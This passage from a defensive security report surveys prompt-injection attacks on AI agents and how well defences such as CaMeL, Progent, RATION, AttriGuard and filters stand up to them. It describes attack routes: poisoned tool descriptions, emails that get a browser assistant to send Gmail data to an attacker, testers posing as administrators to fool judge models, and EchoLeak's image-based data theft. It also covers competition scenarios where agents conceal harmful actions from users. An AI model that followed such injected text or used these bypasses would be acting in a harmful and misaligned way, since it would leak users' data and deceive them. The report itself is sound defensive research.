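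Adaptation has added much less against some recent models. Damianakis and Psounis ran four adaptive attackers against Claude Haiku 5.5, and the best one broke 6 of 97 scenarios after more than 500 attempts at each, compared with 4 for the fixed attack. On Qwen3.6-35B, the attack success rate rose from 10.4% with the fixed attack to 84.1% with the best adaptive one. Haiku's result is encouraging, but the attackers used small open models to write their messages, and more capable models might break more scenarios. In the swarm study, Gemini 4 Argon looked invulnerable until a more capable model attacked it.

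### How strong the test attacker should be

Researchers disagree about what an operator should conclude from tests with such powerful attackers. Damianakis and Psounis point out that their test attacker knows the user's current task and gets hundreds of attempts. A real attacker rarely knows the task, and every failed attempt may raise an alarm. They say their figures do not estimate real-world risk. A company that judged its scanner only by tests with an unlimited attacker might switch it off, even though it stops a lot of crude malicious mail. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors are useful against unsophisticated attacks.

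On this view, a defence is worthwhile if it makes attacks take more effort or money. Google DeepMind (2025) accepts that no model is completely immune and aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. SecurityWeek reports that in the company's research, one adaptive method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 in an email scenario and 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. An attacker who needs many more attempts may give up or get caught.

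A claim of security is about the strongest attacker a system could realistically face. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains that the company makes its test attacks as strong as possible because weak ones reveal little about a system's susceptibility. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust. Researchers can only try to break it and fail, and that failure means little unless they tried hard.

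Both positions are reasonable, but they support different claims. A static test can support the claim that a scanner reduces the number of malicious emails that reach the model, but not that it will keep the profit forecast inside the company, because an attacker needs only one success to get the forecast out.

The argument from cost also has a weak point, because it assumes that the attacker has to practise on the company's own system, where failures leave traces. Someone who can download the same model or detector can test a thousand attempts in private before sending one email. Newer models also make attackers stronger without any extra effort, as the swarm study found when it replaced one Gemini model with a newer one, so a test attacker that seems unrealistically capable this year may soon be available to anyone.

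For the email assistant, the company could run both kinds of test and enter the results separately in its worksheet. The static result would show whether the scanner still catches known attacks after an update. Alongside the adaptive result, the company should record the attacking model, the information it had about the controls, the feedback it received after each attempt, the number of attempts and which other controls were on. If the attacker still gets through the scanner, the labels and the task classifier, the company should assume that a determined outsider can control the model's requests, and rely on the tool permissions and the allowlist to limit what those requests can do.

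## Experiments with adaptive attackers against controls outside the model

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested relied on prompts, training or detectors, so their results do not show how well ordinary code that checks an agent's actions withstands an adaptive attacker.

### How a policy monitor decides

In *RATION* (2026), Du, Chaudhari and colleagues at the search company Perplexity describe a policy monitor that takes some of its rules from the user's request. In their example, a user asks an agent to process a quote and email an acknowledgement to one named person. The quote contains an attacker's instructions to email it to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the company's system.

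Before the agent starts, a language model turns the user's request into rules, in this case that email may go only to the named person. It also assigns the request to a category of similar tasks. Each category has a list of tools and limits on activity, both based on records of earlier tasks. From then on, ordinary code handles every tool call:

1. It intercepts the call before the tool runs.
2. It checks that the category's list includes the tool.
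3. It compares the arguments, such as the recipient, with the rules from the user's request.
4. It works out whether the call would take the session's totals over a limit.
5. It runs the call and updates the totals, or stops the call and tells the agent why.

The acknowledgement goes out because the tool is on the list, the recipient matches and the totals are within their limits. The email to the auditor fails at step 3 because the user named a different recipient. Persuasive wording in the quote does not affect this check because the monitor receives only the tool and its arguments.

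The limits based on earlier tasks are less strict. When a call would exceed one, the monitor asks the agent to reconsider and raises that limit by half. In the example, the agent gives up on the attacker's task. A compromised model that kept trying could continue, and after three interventions the limit would be about 3.4 times its original value.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that keeps outside text away from the model that makes the plan. A "privileged" model writes a short program from the user's request alone. A second, "quarantined" model reads outside text and extracts values from it, but cannot call tools. Ordinary code then runs the program.

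Suppose an employee asks the email assistant to read a supplier's latest quote and send the total to the finance director. The privileged model writes a program that finds the quote, has the quarantined model extract the total, and sends the result to the director. If the quote also contains an instruction to send out the profit forecast, the privileged model never reads it. The quarantined model might follow it, but it can only return a wrong total.

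CaMeL also applies taint tracking. It labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks these labels against a policy before every tool call. For example, the policy could let text from a supplier's quote appear in the body of a message to a colleague. If the program took the recipient's address from the quote, the policy could refuse the call or require the employee's approval.

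This design guarantees that outside text cannot add a step to the plan or supply an argument where the policy forbids it. The guarantee does not cover false information, so the director may still receive a wrong total. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude this kind of harm. The developers also demonstrated two side channels, through which information leaks without appearing in any argument that the code checks. For example, if a program opens an outside web page only when a private file contains a certain word, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the file contains that word. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, which is a mistake if an attacker has tricked the user into pasting the attacker's text into it.

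CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used almost three times as many tokens. Other teams have found larger losses on the same benchmark without an attack. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks from 66.7% to 26.3% with GPT-4o-mini and from 77.2% to 52.6% with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a fall from 58% to 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. These losses are not directly comparable with the developers' result, because an undefended agent under attack also fails some of the user's tasks. *AttriGuard* also reports that CaMeL increased the average time per task under attack from 11 to 165 seconds.

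### AutoDojo's adaptive attack

The attacker in *AutoDojo* learns only how often each text succeeded, not which defence the agent uses or why an attempt failed. A language model rewrites the best attempts so far, as in the search attack by Nasr and colleagues, but here it also has to guess what kind of defence is active. After six rounds, the search returns the most successful new text, which has to work across different user requests.

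The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on 389 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. The last column gives the share of tasks the agent completed when it was not under attack.

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
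| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

PIGuard, ProtectAI and DataFilter remove suspicious text before the agent reads it. The other four restrict the agent's actions. In Progent, a language model writes rules about tools and their arguments, and ordinary code enforces the rules. DRIFT plans a sequence of tool calls in advance and uses a language model to check whether later actions fit the plan. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive argument came from outside content rather than the user.

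The full results in *AutoDojo* show that Progent, CaMeL and ROPE all held against the adaptive attack. One of the paper's charts names Progent as the only defence against which the attack gained nothing, but it compares just five defences that had kept the fixed attack's success rate low. In Progent, CaMeL and ROPE, ordinary code makes the final decision by checking the call or the origin of its arguments, so rewording the injection doesn't help unless it also changes the rules. When a user's request leaves the choice of action open, Progent often permits only tools that read data, which blocks payments however ordinary the attacker's text looks. Adapting the attack more than doubled its success rate against DRIFT, which still has a model judge the agent's actions.

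Progent did slightly worse on other models. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one on three of the other four, although its overall success rate never exceeded 4.6%. The largest increase was on DeepSeek-v4-Flash for the vaguest requests, such as an instruction to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. The attack success rate on these requests rose from 4.2% to 20.8%, but that is only 5 of 24 cases.

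A real attacker might do better for two reasons. The search had to return a new text even when the fixed attack worked better, whereas a real attacker would use the more effective one. For Progent and DRIFT, the attacks were also developed against a version of the defence that used GPT-OSS-120B as its supporting model, while the final test used GPT-4o.

### A second test of Progent

Progent can use a model to update its policy while the agent works, and that model reads the results of tool calls. Narisetty and colleagues attacked this model with text that presented the attacker's action as harmless, already authorised and necessary for the task, so that the model would add the required tool to the policy.

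The agent and the policy writer were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The test covered eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings, and the team ran it three times. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Setting | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack messaging | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
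| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% is weak evidence of how Progent would fare against a capable adaptive attacker. An attacker with both texts could use the adaptive one in banking and the standard one in Slack, raising the average to 4.8%. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the gentler wording aimed at the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. If so, fewer harmful calls reached the monitor, so the attack tested it less. Recording how often the agent proposed the attacker's call, as Aljumaily and colleagues did, would show whether this happened.

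The attack also used a single template and did not change after a failure. Three runs show that this template reliably fails, but another might succeed. The workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison because the model ignored the injections there even without a defence. Nobody tried an attack that used only tools the policy already allowed.

Progent's developers ran adaptive tests with GPT-4o, in which attacks succeeded between about 0.5% and 4.2% of the time. The two teams' results agree, which is mildly encouraging, but both teams aimed their attacks mainly at the policy writer. Narisetty and colleagues work at LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on controls of this kind, and they call their results preliminary. They also found that, on the small model, Progent reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1% and required about 15 times as many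 model calls per task.

### RATION under 200 attempts per task

Du and colleagues gave their attacker more information and more attempts. It started with information about the user's request, the available tools and how RATION works. After each attempt, it received feedback on what the agent had done and which actions had triggered the defence. Two automated methods, PAIR and an evolutionary search, could each run the agent up to 200 times per task. The tasks came from the telecom section of DTap, a benchmark whose fixed attacks were also generated by an automated attacker.

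| Attack | RATION | RATION with tool descriptions restored |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| One hand-written adaptive attack | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| PAIR | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| Evolutionary search | 15.7% | 1.2% |

The hand-written attack was again less successful than the fixed ones. A tester who stopped after that attack would have reported an adaptive attack success rate of 0.6%, even though a persistent attacker could reach 15.7%.

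Every success by the two automated methods relied on changing a tool's description, the text that tells the model what the tool does. In one case, the attacker added a false billing rule to the description of the tool that looks up bills. The agent requested the right customer's bill and received the correct amount of $75.89, but told the user that they owed $80. Every tool call followed the policy, so the monitor had nothing to flag.

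RATION's design assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so Du and colleagues restored the original descriptions before each run and let the attacker start again. This lowered both rates to 1.2%. For tools from outside suppliers, the hash check that Schneider recommends would detect the same kind of change. But RATION doesn't check whether the agent's final answer is true, so false information from a source other than the tool descriptions could still mislead the user.

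The DTap results also give reason to doubt that policy controls almost always stop attacks. Across the benchmark's 14 domains, fixed attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time against CaMeL and 31.1% against Progent, compared with 38.7% without any defence. On AgentDojo, the same team measured 0.2% for CaMeL and 7.1% for Progent. Changed tool descriptions may explain part of this gap, and CaMeL may also have lacked detailed enough policies for the new tools. An operator can't assume that a low attack success rate on AgentDojo will carry over to different tools.

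### AttriGuard's second run

AttriGuard also checks tool calls from outside the agent, but it relies much more on models. When the agent proposes a call, a language model rewrites the outside text to make it less commanding. For example, it changes "You should send the report" to a statement that the text says someone should send the report. The agent's model then repeats the step with the rewritten text. If it proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows it. If it proposes the same tool with different arguments, another language model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If it doesn't propose the tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

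Like MELON, AttriGuard compares two runs, but it keeps the user's request in both and changes only the outside text. He et al. tested both systems with a search attack that used information about how the defence worked and which calls it had blocked. On 61 AgentDojo cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack succeeded against MELON in 82.0% of cases and against AttriGuard in 6.6%, within 200 attempts per case. Raising the limit to 500 brought no further successes against AttriGuard. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent's model, the attack succeeded against AttriGuard in 9.8% of cases.

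This is a strong result for a model-based control, but the 6.6% is based on only four successes, so the true rate in similar cases could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 16%. He and colleagues also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text entirely determine what the agent does, such as completing a to-do list that an attacker can edit. *AutoDojo* found that undefended agents and text filters were usually most vulnerable on such tasks.

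The adaptive test used AttriGuard's strictest setting, but the main measurements of task completion used a milder one. In a separate test with GPT-4.1-mini, moving to the strictest setting lowered the task completion rate from 70.6% to 67.6%, and 12.2% of fixed attacks succeeded at the weakest setting. An operator should measure security and usefulness at the same setting.

### Which decisions still depend on a model

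A control can run outside the agent and still depend on a model's judgement. The table separates those judgements from what ordinary code enforces.

| System | What a model does | What ordinary code enforces |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Writes the program and extracts values from outside text | Where each argument may come from |
| Progent | Writes and updates the policy | Which tools and arguments the policy allows |
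| RATION | Chooses the task category, extracts the user's limits and labels tools by risk | Permitted tools, arguments and running totals |
| AttriGuard | Rewrites outside text, repeats the step and judges differences | Whether two calls match, and the resulting block |

An adaptive attacker will look for a model that reads outside text and can change what the code permits. CaMeL's quarantined model reads outside text but cannot change the plan. RATION's policy writer finishes before the agent reads any outside data, but it uses the tools' declared interfaces, which is another reason to protect those interfaces. Progent's policy writer is more exposed because it reads tool results before it updates the rules.

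One fix for Progent is to let updates remove permissions but never add them. Progent has a setting for this, but Narisetty and colleagues left it off because they were testing the default configuration. With the setting on, an attacker could no longer get the policy writer to permit another tool. However, the agent would fail at a legitimate task if it found partway through that it needed another tool. The operator could instead let the user approve additions, but the user would then receive more approval requests.

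### Permitted harm and missing rules

An attacker who can't change the policy can try to do harm through actions it allows. Suppose a user asks a banking agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has put their own account number in the bill. The user has authorised a payment but hasn't said which account should receive it. A rule that permits payments will allow this one, and Progent's check does not consider where the account number came from.

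ROPE and CaMeL can check this, but that only partly solves the problem, because the account number on a genuine bill also comes from the file. A rule against outside account numbers therefore blocks both the genuine and the fraudulent payment. Asking the user to confirm the account would help only if the user knows the right number. A company could do better by having ordinary code compare the account with its records of previous payments to that supplier, and requiring approval for any change.

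Repeating a permitted action can also cause harm. An injected log entry might make an agent restart a service so often that it never becomes available, even though the rules allow each restart. RATION's running totals address this problem if someone has set a sensible limit.

Missing rules are the most direct kind of misconfiguration, and Aljumaily and colleagues found that harm rose steeply as the number of missing rules increased. A fallback rule can also be dangerous. If a request fits none of RATION's categories, the system permits every available tool and applies the highest limits from any category, so unusual requests get the weakest protection. An operator could test the fallback with such requests and restrict it to tools that only read data.

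Labels can fail in the same way. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES, another system that tracks where data came from, treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

### Lost usefulness, the work of writing policy and adoption

The main objection to strict controls is that they stop agents from doing their jobs. Du and colleagues argue that an agent often has to act on information it discovers during a task, and that a control may not be able to distinguish this information from manipulation. They compared several systems on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, whose tasks are more open-ended. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when there was no attack.

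| Defence | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 68.3% |
| CaMeL | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Progent | 80.9% | 6.7% |
| DRIFT | 73.1% | 36.7% |
| AttriGuard | 78.2% | 36.7% |
| RATION | 83.6% | 63.3% |

Progent barely reduced the agent's usefulness on AgentDojo but made it almost useless on AgentDyn. CaMeL's attack success rate on AgentDyn was 0.2%, but the agent completed no tasks. Attack success rates therefore mean little unless the tester also reports how many tasks the agent still completes.

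RATION's result suggests that a control can limit attacks without preventing most open-ended work. Only 1.4% of attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against it. *AutoDojo* found a similar result for ROPE. With GPT-4o-mini, the agent completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks, compared with 46.7% without a defence, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.9% of the time. However, Du and colleagues were testing their own control, and several of the researchers behind *AutoDojo* also helped develop ROPE. AgentDyn also has only 60 user tasks, so small differences between defences may be due to chance.

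Someone also has to write the policies. CaMeL needs detailed rules for each set of tools, and *AutoDojo* left it out of the AgentDyn tests for this reason. Progent and RATION reduce the work by having a model write some or all of the rules. RATION also needs records of similar tasks, which a new agent won't have. When Du and colleagues replaced these records with artificial tasks, attack success rates changed by less than one percentage point, but the share of completed tasks fell from 63.3% to 53.3% on AgentDyn and from 80% to 48% on another benchmark.

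Hand-written rules are most practical when an agent has few dangerous tools and a predictable job. The rules are then short enough for a person to check, and they don't need rewriting every time an attacker finds new wording. For a general assistant with hundreds of tools, it is harder to choose between writing the rules by hand and having a model write them, because a model can write them faster but may get them wrong.

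Another objection is that companies won't adopt controls that require them to rebuild their agents. This applies to CaMeL, which replaces how an agent plans and runs its work. Narisetty and colleagues reply that Progent can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, and conclude that adding such a control to a working agent is already feasible, at least in prototype. This removes one technical obstacle, but it is not evidence that many companies use these systems.

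A company can also start with a much smaller control, such as the email assistant's recipient allowlist, which is a policy monitor with one rule. The company could then require approval whenever the recipient's address came from an outside message, and count how many ordinary tasks this interrupts before restricting another tool.

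## Red-team competitions and professional assessments

A red team is a group of people who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Software has caught up with people at one part of this work, which is writing text that makes a model obey an outsider. In the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, human participants still did better than the search algorithm. In 2026, Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public competition and found that GPT-5.5, asked to write a single attack, did about as well as the human entrants, while GPT-Red did much better.

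### What people still add

In these comparisons, the attacker's goal and the place where the attacker's text would go were set in advance. Someone testing a company's agent has to find out who can talk to it, which files it can write and where it keeps its passwords, and may then use a password from one system to get into another. Automated attackers are starting to work outside simulations too (GPT-Red hijacked a real AI-run vending machine), but the four failures NVIDIA's testers kept finding concern access and permissions more than the wording of an attack.

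Software is better than human testers at volume and repetition. A company can rerun an automated attacker after every model change, whereas a human assessment covers the system as it was during the test.

### Competitions and commissioned assessments

Public competitions and private assessments of agents produce different kinds of evidence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition that the security company Gray Swan held in late 2025. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes an assessment of Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Perplexity, which makes Comet, paid for the assessment.

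| | Gray Swan competition | Comet assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A share of $40,000 in prizes | A fee from the developer |
| System | 13 models in simulated tasks, with outside filters off | One browser before its launch |
| Entry point and goal | Set by the organiser | Chosen by the testers |
| Starting information | The conversation so far and the exact action to trigger | A map of the product's tools and data flows |
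| Feedback | The agent's response to each attempt, and a verdict on request | The browser's behaviour, plus contact with its developers |
| Published result | Success rates by model | Working exploits and recommendations |

Prizes influence what participants look for. In an earlier and larger competition, Gray Swan (2025) rewarded people for finding many successful attacks and for being the first to break a particular model in a particular task. The first kind of prize encourages participants to reuse a trick that works, and the second encourages them to try targets that nobody has broken. Professional testers are paid regardless of what they find, but the client can limit what they attack and may decide whether the results become public, so published assessments may not be typical.

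A developer can use both competitions and professional assessments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the company Reflection, lists a test in Gray Swan's arena, a public bug bounty and external red-teaming among the model's pre-release evaluations.

### The Gray Swan competition

Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack AI agents in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The agents used tools, wrote code or operated a graphical interface. In each scenario, the participant had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action by writing one piece of outside text, such as an email or a code comment. In most scenarios, the agent's reply to the user also had to hide what had happened. In one, the user asked for urgent emails, and the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and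 leave it out of its summary.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable. Newer models have since replaced most of these. General ability was a poor guide to resistance, since Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro have similar scores on a difficult science test but different attack success rates.

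The models differ less when results are counted by scenario rather than by attempt. Participants eventually broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. That is less than a threefold difference, compared with a 17-fold difference per attempt. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate on every model, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks.

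The per-attempt rates overstate the risk in one way, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger. A real outsider would seldom have either piece of information, and might also face filters that Gray Swan had asked the vendors to switch off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

The rates understate the risk in one respect, because they count a harmful action only if the agent's reply is also deceptive enough. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those counted. If the email assistant leaks a profit forecast, the forecast has been exposed even if the assistant mentions it afterwards.

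Developers of the tested models helped shape the competition. Anthropic, whose models did best, proposed it and commented on its design. The competition anonymized model names differently for each participant, which made it hard to target one company's models. The choice of scenarios could still have affected the results, although several other developers and two government institutes also gave advice.

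### Attacks recorded in the arena

After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5. A company that runs a resistant model therefore learns little by testing it with attacks developed against a weak one. The high figures may be somewhat inflated, because participants could adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on another during the competition.

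A few people strongly influenced these results. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that, between them, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that person, the competition might not have revealed that so many models shared this weakness.

Attacks recorded in the arena now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models and some Claude models. Kurakin and colleagues conclude from this that human red-teaming there is close to saturation, meaning that it can hardly find anything more. The figure doesn't support that conclusion, because the transferred attacks are fixed texts tuned to different models, and an adaptive attacker would revise them when they failed.

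The recorded attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 only 2.5% of the time, yet people who could practise on it broke about a third of the scenarios. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts attacks and the second counts scenarios, but they show that a low transfer rate doesn't rule out successful adaptive attacks.

Recorded attacks also become less effective for reasons that have little to do with a model's general resistance to attack. Many failed when Gray Swan reran them on the same model they had originally beaten. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, says that developers receive the attacks on their own models and on open-weight models to train defences. A later model may therefore have learned to resist only these attacks or similar ones. New attacks can still succeed, as the agent swarm's did against Gemini 4 Argon.

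Gray Swan plans to hold competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and the latest models. In *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says competitions are valuable because participants can tailor their attacks to a target, as real attackers do.

### Six months of assessments at NVIDIA

The competition tested models in prepared scenarios. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, published in July 2026, covers whole agents with their tools, accounts and networks. Over six months, the company's red team assessed systems ranging from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time. The systems it exploited typically had the same failures.

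| Failure | Which question it falls under | Assumption that broke | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access control on the agent | Misconfiguration: the control is absent | Only the right people give the agent tasks | Name the authorised users, and give the agent no more rights than the person using it |
| Tools that run arbitrary code | Misconfiguration: the permission is too broad. Bypass, if a reviewing model approves the command | A routine command does only routine things | Remove the tool, or isolate it and permit only a short list of commands |
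| No outbound network limits | Misconfiguration: the control is absent | The agent contacts only the services it needs | Refuse every connection that is not on a list |
| Secrets in plain text | Misconfiguration: the agent can read too much. Bypass, if they leave through the chat | The agent will not repeat its own credentials | Keep secrets in a separate manager and issue short-lived, narrow credentials |

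Missing access control was the most common failure. The testers found agents that held an individual employee's credentials but answered any authorised user of the internal network. An attacker with access to that network can ask the agent directly instead of hiding instructions in an email. The email assistant's worksheet doesn't cover this failure, because in all 15 rows the person giving the assistant its task is the employee who owns the mailbox. If the company connected the assistant to a shared chat channel, a colleague could ask it for the profit forecast.

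The second failure involves tools such as a command line, through which an agent can run almost any program. Some owners have another model review each command. Installing a software package or running tests is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the reviewer tends to approve it, even though the package or tests may contain an attacker's code. An attack can therefore get through a review that is working as configured.

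Removing an agent's access to the command line doesn't always stop an attacker from running code. If the agent can write files anywhere, an attacker may get it to change a settings file that another program later runs. NVIDIA's fix is to have the operating system let the agent write only to a folder from which nothing can run.

NVIDIA reports that outbound network limits slowed the testers down and made their attacks less reliable. Instead of opening a direct connection to the machine running the agent, as they could without the limits, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself. This meant getting past output filters and starting new sessions whenever the agent began to refuse. NVIDIA gives no measurements, but its account is useful evidence that a control can be worth having even if it doesn't stop every attack.

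The limits did not protect secrets that the agents could read. The testers led agents step by step into repeating credentials in the chat, which the network rules did not cover.

Most of these failures were therefore missing controls or excessive permissions. Clever attacks mattered more where owners had relied on a model to protect itself. The precaution NVIDIA saw most often was an instruction to the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as judge. The testers got past both by posing as administrators, escalating their requests gradually, or making a harmful step look like part of normal work. How much damage they could then do depended on which deterministic controls were missing.

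A company can look for all four failures before it hires testers. It can read the list of authorised users, the agent's permissions and the network rules, then search the agent's environment for credentials. Skilled testers are more useful after the company has fixed what it finds, because they then have to look for attacks that an inspection would miss.

NVIDIA's account can't show how common the failures are among agents in general, because it describes what the team typically saw in agents it had exploited. Owners who ask for an assessment may also differ from those who don't. A general estimate would need a sample chosen without regard to weakness, such as a survey of agents reachable from the internet.

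### The assessment of the Comet browser

Trail of Bits began its work for Perplexity with a threat model. The team divided the Comet browser into two zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and traced how the assistant's tools moved data between them. The assistant could read web pages, search the browsing history and operate the browser much as a person would, including on sites where the user was logged in.

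The map showed a possible attack path from a hostile web page to the user's mailbox and out to the attacker's server. In April 2025, the testers built five exploits that used this path. In each, the user asked for a summary of a page the attacker controlled, and the assistant then opened the user's Gmail account and sent emails to the attacker.

The assumption that the assistant would treat a web page only as material to summarise proved false. No control reliably separated the page's text from the user's or developer's instructions, and a session that only had to summarise a page could still open private mail and send data out. The session had all three properties in Meta's Agents Rule of Two. Trail of Bits recommends treating the developer's instructions, the user's input and outside content as separate levels of trust, and removing every capability that the agent's main job doesn't require.

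One exploit worked only because the testers had accidentally misspelled some words. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the message as fraudulent. A developer who had tested only the corrected version would have concluded that the assistant could resist this attack.

The exploits prove that the weaknesses existed before launch, but Trail of Bits doesn't publish how often each exploit worked. It also refers readers to Perplexity for the repairs and reports no independent test of them.

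### Controls that testers did not break

Some companies that test AI agents also sell protection for AI systems. Milliman's *Securing AI agents* (2026) describes a test by one such company, DeepKeep, of a demonstration travel agent that Milliman, a consulting firm, had built. Milliman does not state who paid for the test. DeepKeep ran automated attacks at scale, and its researchers handled the more difficult conversations by hand. They used the agent's public interface and did not see its code.

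Several of the nine findings were again problems with permissions and limits. For example, the testers persuaded the agent to add a column to the hotel database, which no traveller needs to do. A very broad question triggered so many tool calls that an outside service reached its usage limit.

Milliman then tried DeepKeep's own firewall on incoming requests and reports that it blocked 94% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 6% chance of success, an attacker has a 46% chance of getting through at least once in ten attempts. Milliman does not say how many attacks the 94% figure is based on, or indicate that the attacker adapted to the firewall.

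Even a large test that fails to break a control leaves some doubt. Participants in the Gray Swan competition made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or roughly 320 per scenario if spread evenly. By the rule of three, no successes in 320 independent attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of nearly 1%, and a more skilled attacker might succeed more often.

A professional report that lists only successful attacks gives the client even less information. If the report doesn't mention a control, the testers may have attacked it for a week without success, or they may never have reached it. The company with the email assistant should ask its testers to record what they tried against each control, what access they had and how long they spent. It can then mark the controls they never attacked as untested in its worksheet.

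## Vulnerability reports: controls that failed in released products

Vulnerability reports describe weaknesses in products that people already use, whereas Trail of Bits found the Comet browser's weaknesses before its launch. Researchers usually tell the vendor privately first, so that it can fix the flaw before anyone publishes the details. Most such flaws then get a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and a severity score from 0 to 10.

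A published flaw is useful for what-if analysis if the analyst can work out what the product's designers assumed. Another company's agent may depend on the same assumption even if it shares no code with the product.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email and files. In January 2025, Aim Labs, a research group at Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal this data by sending an employee one email. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email, even if they had never opened it or clicked on anything.

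*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that Microsoft had on this path. A classifier checked incoming text for instructions to an AI. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers. A content security policy, which lists the sites a web page may load content from, kept the browser from fetching images from any other site. Loading an image can leak data because the browser must request it from a server, and the address it requests can contain stolen data.

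Each safeguard depended on an assumption that was false. The classifier relied on injections looking like commands to an AI, but this email read like a request to a human colleague. The filter recognised links in one notation, but the software that displayed the answer also accepted another. The policy relied on approved sites returning their own content, but a Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch any address on request, so it passed the data to the attacker. One email therefore defeated all three safeguards, a common-cause failure even though their weaknesses were unrelated.

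The filter and the policy were deterministic controls that did exactly what their rules required, so an analyst could have found the gaps in those rules without attacking a language model. Only the classifier needed a test with an adaptive attacker. For the filter, the analyst asks "What if the model writes a link in a form that the filter doesn't recognise?" and lists every notation the display software accepts. For the policy, the analyst asks "What if an approved site forwards requests to other sites?" and checks what each site on the list will do at anyone's request.

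Copilot could not send email on its own, so taking away a sending function would not have helped. The data left when the browser displayed the answer, and a policy monitor that checks tool calls would have had nothing to check at that point. Branch D of the email assistant's attack tree has the same gap, because it covers email and other functions that reach outside the company but not the answer on the employee's screen. The tree needs another alternative, D3, in which the employee's browser or mail program loads something from an address in the answer.

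Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations.

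They also recommend labelling outside text as untrusted, but adaptive attackers beat that defence more than 95% of the time in the study by Nasr and colleagues. Excluding outside mail from any session that reads internal files is much safer, but then Copilot can't use that mail to answer questions.

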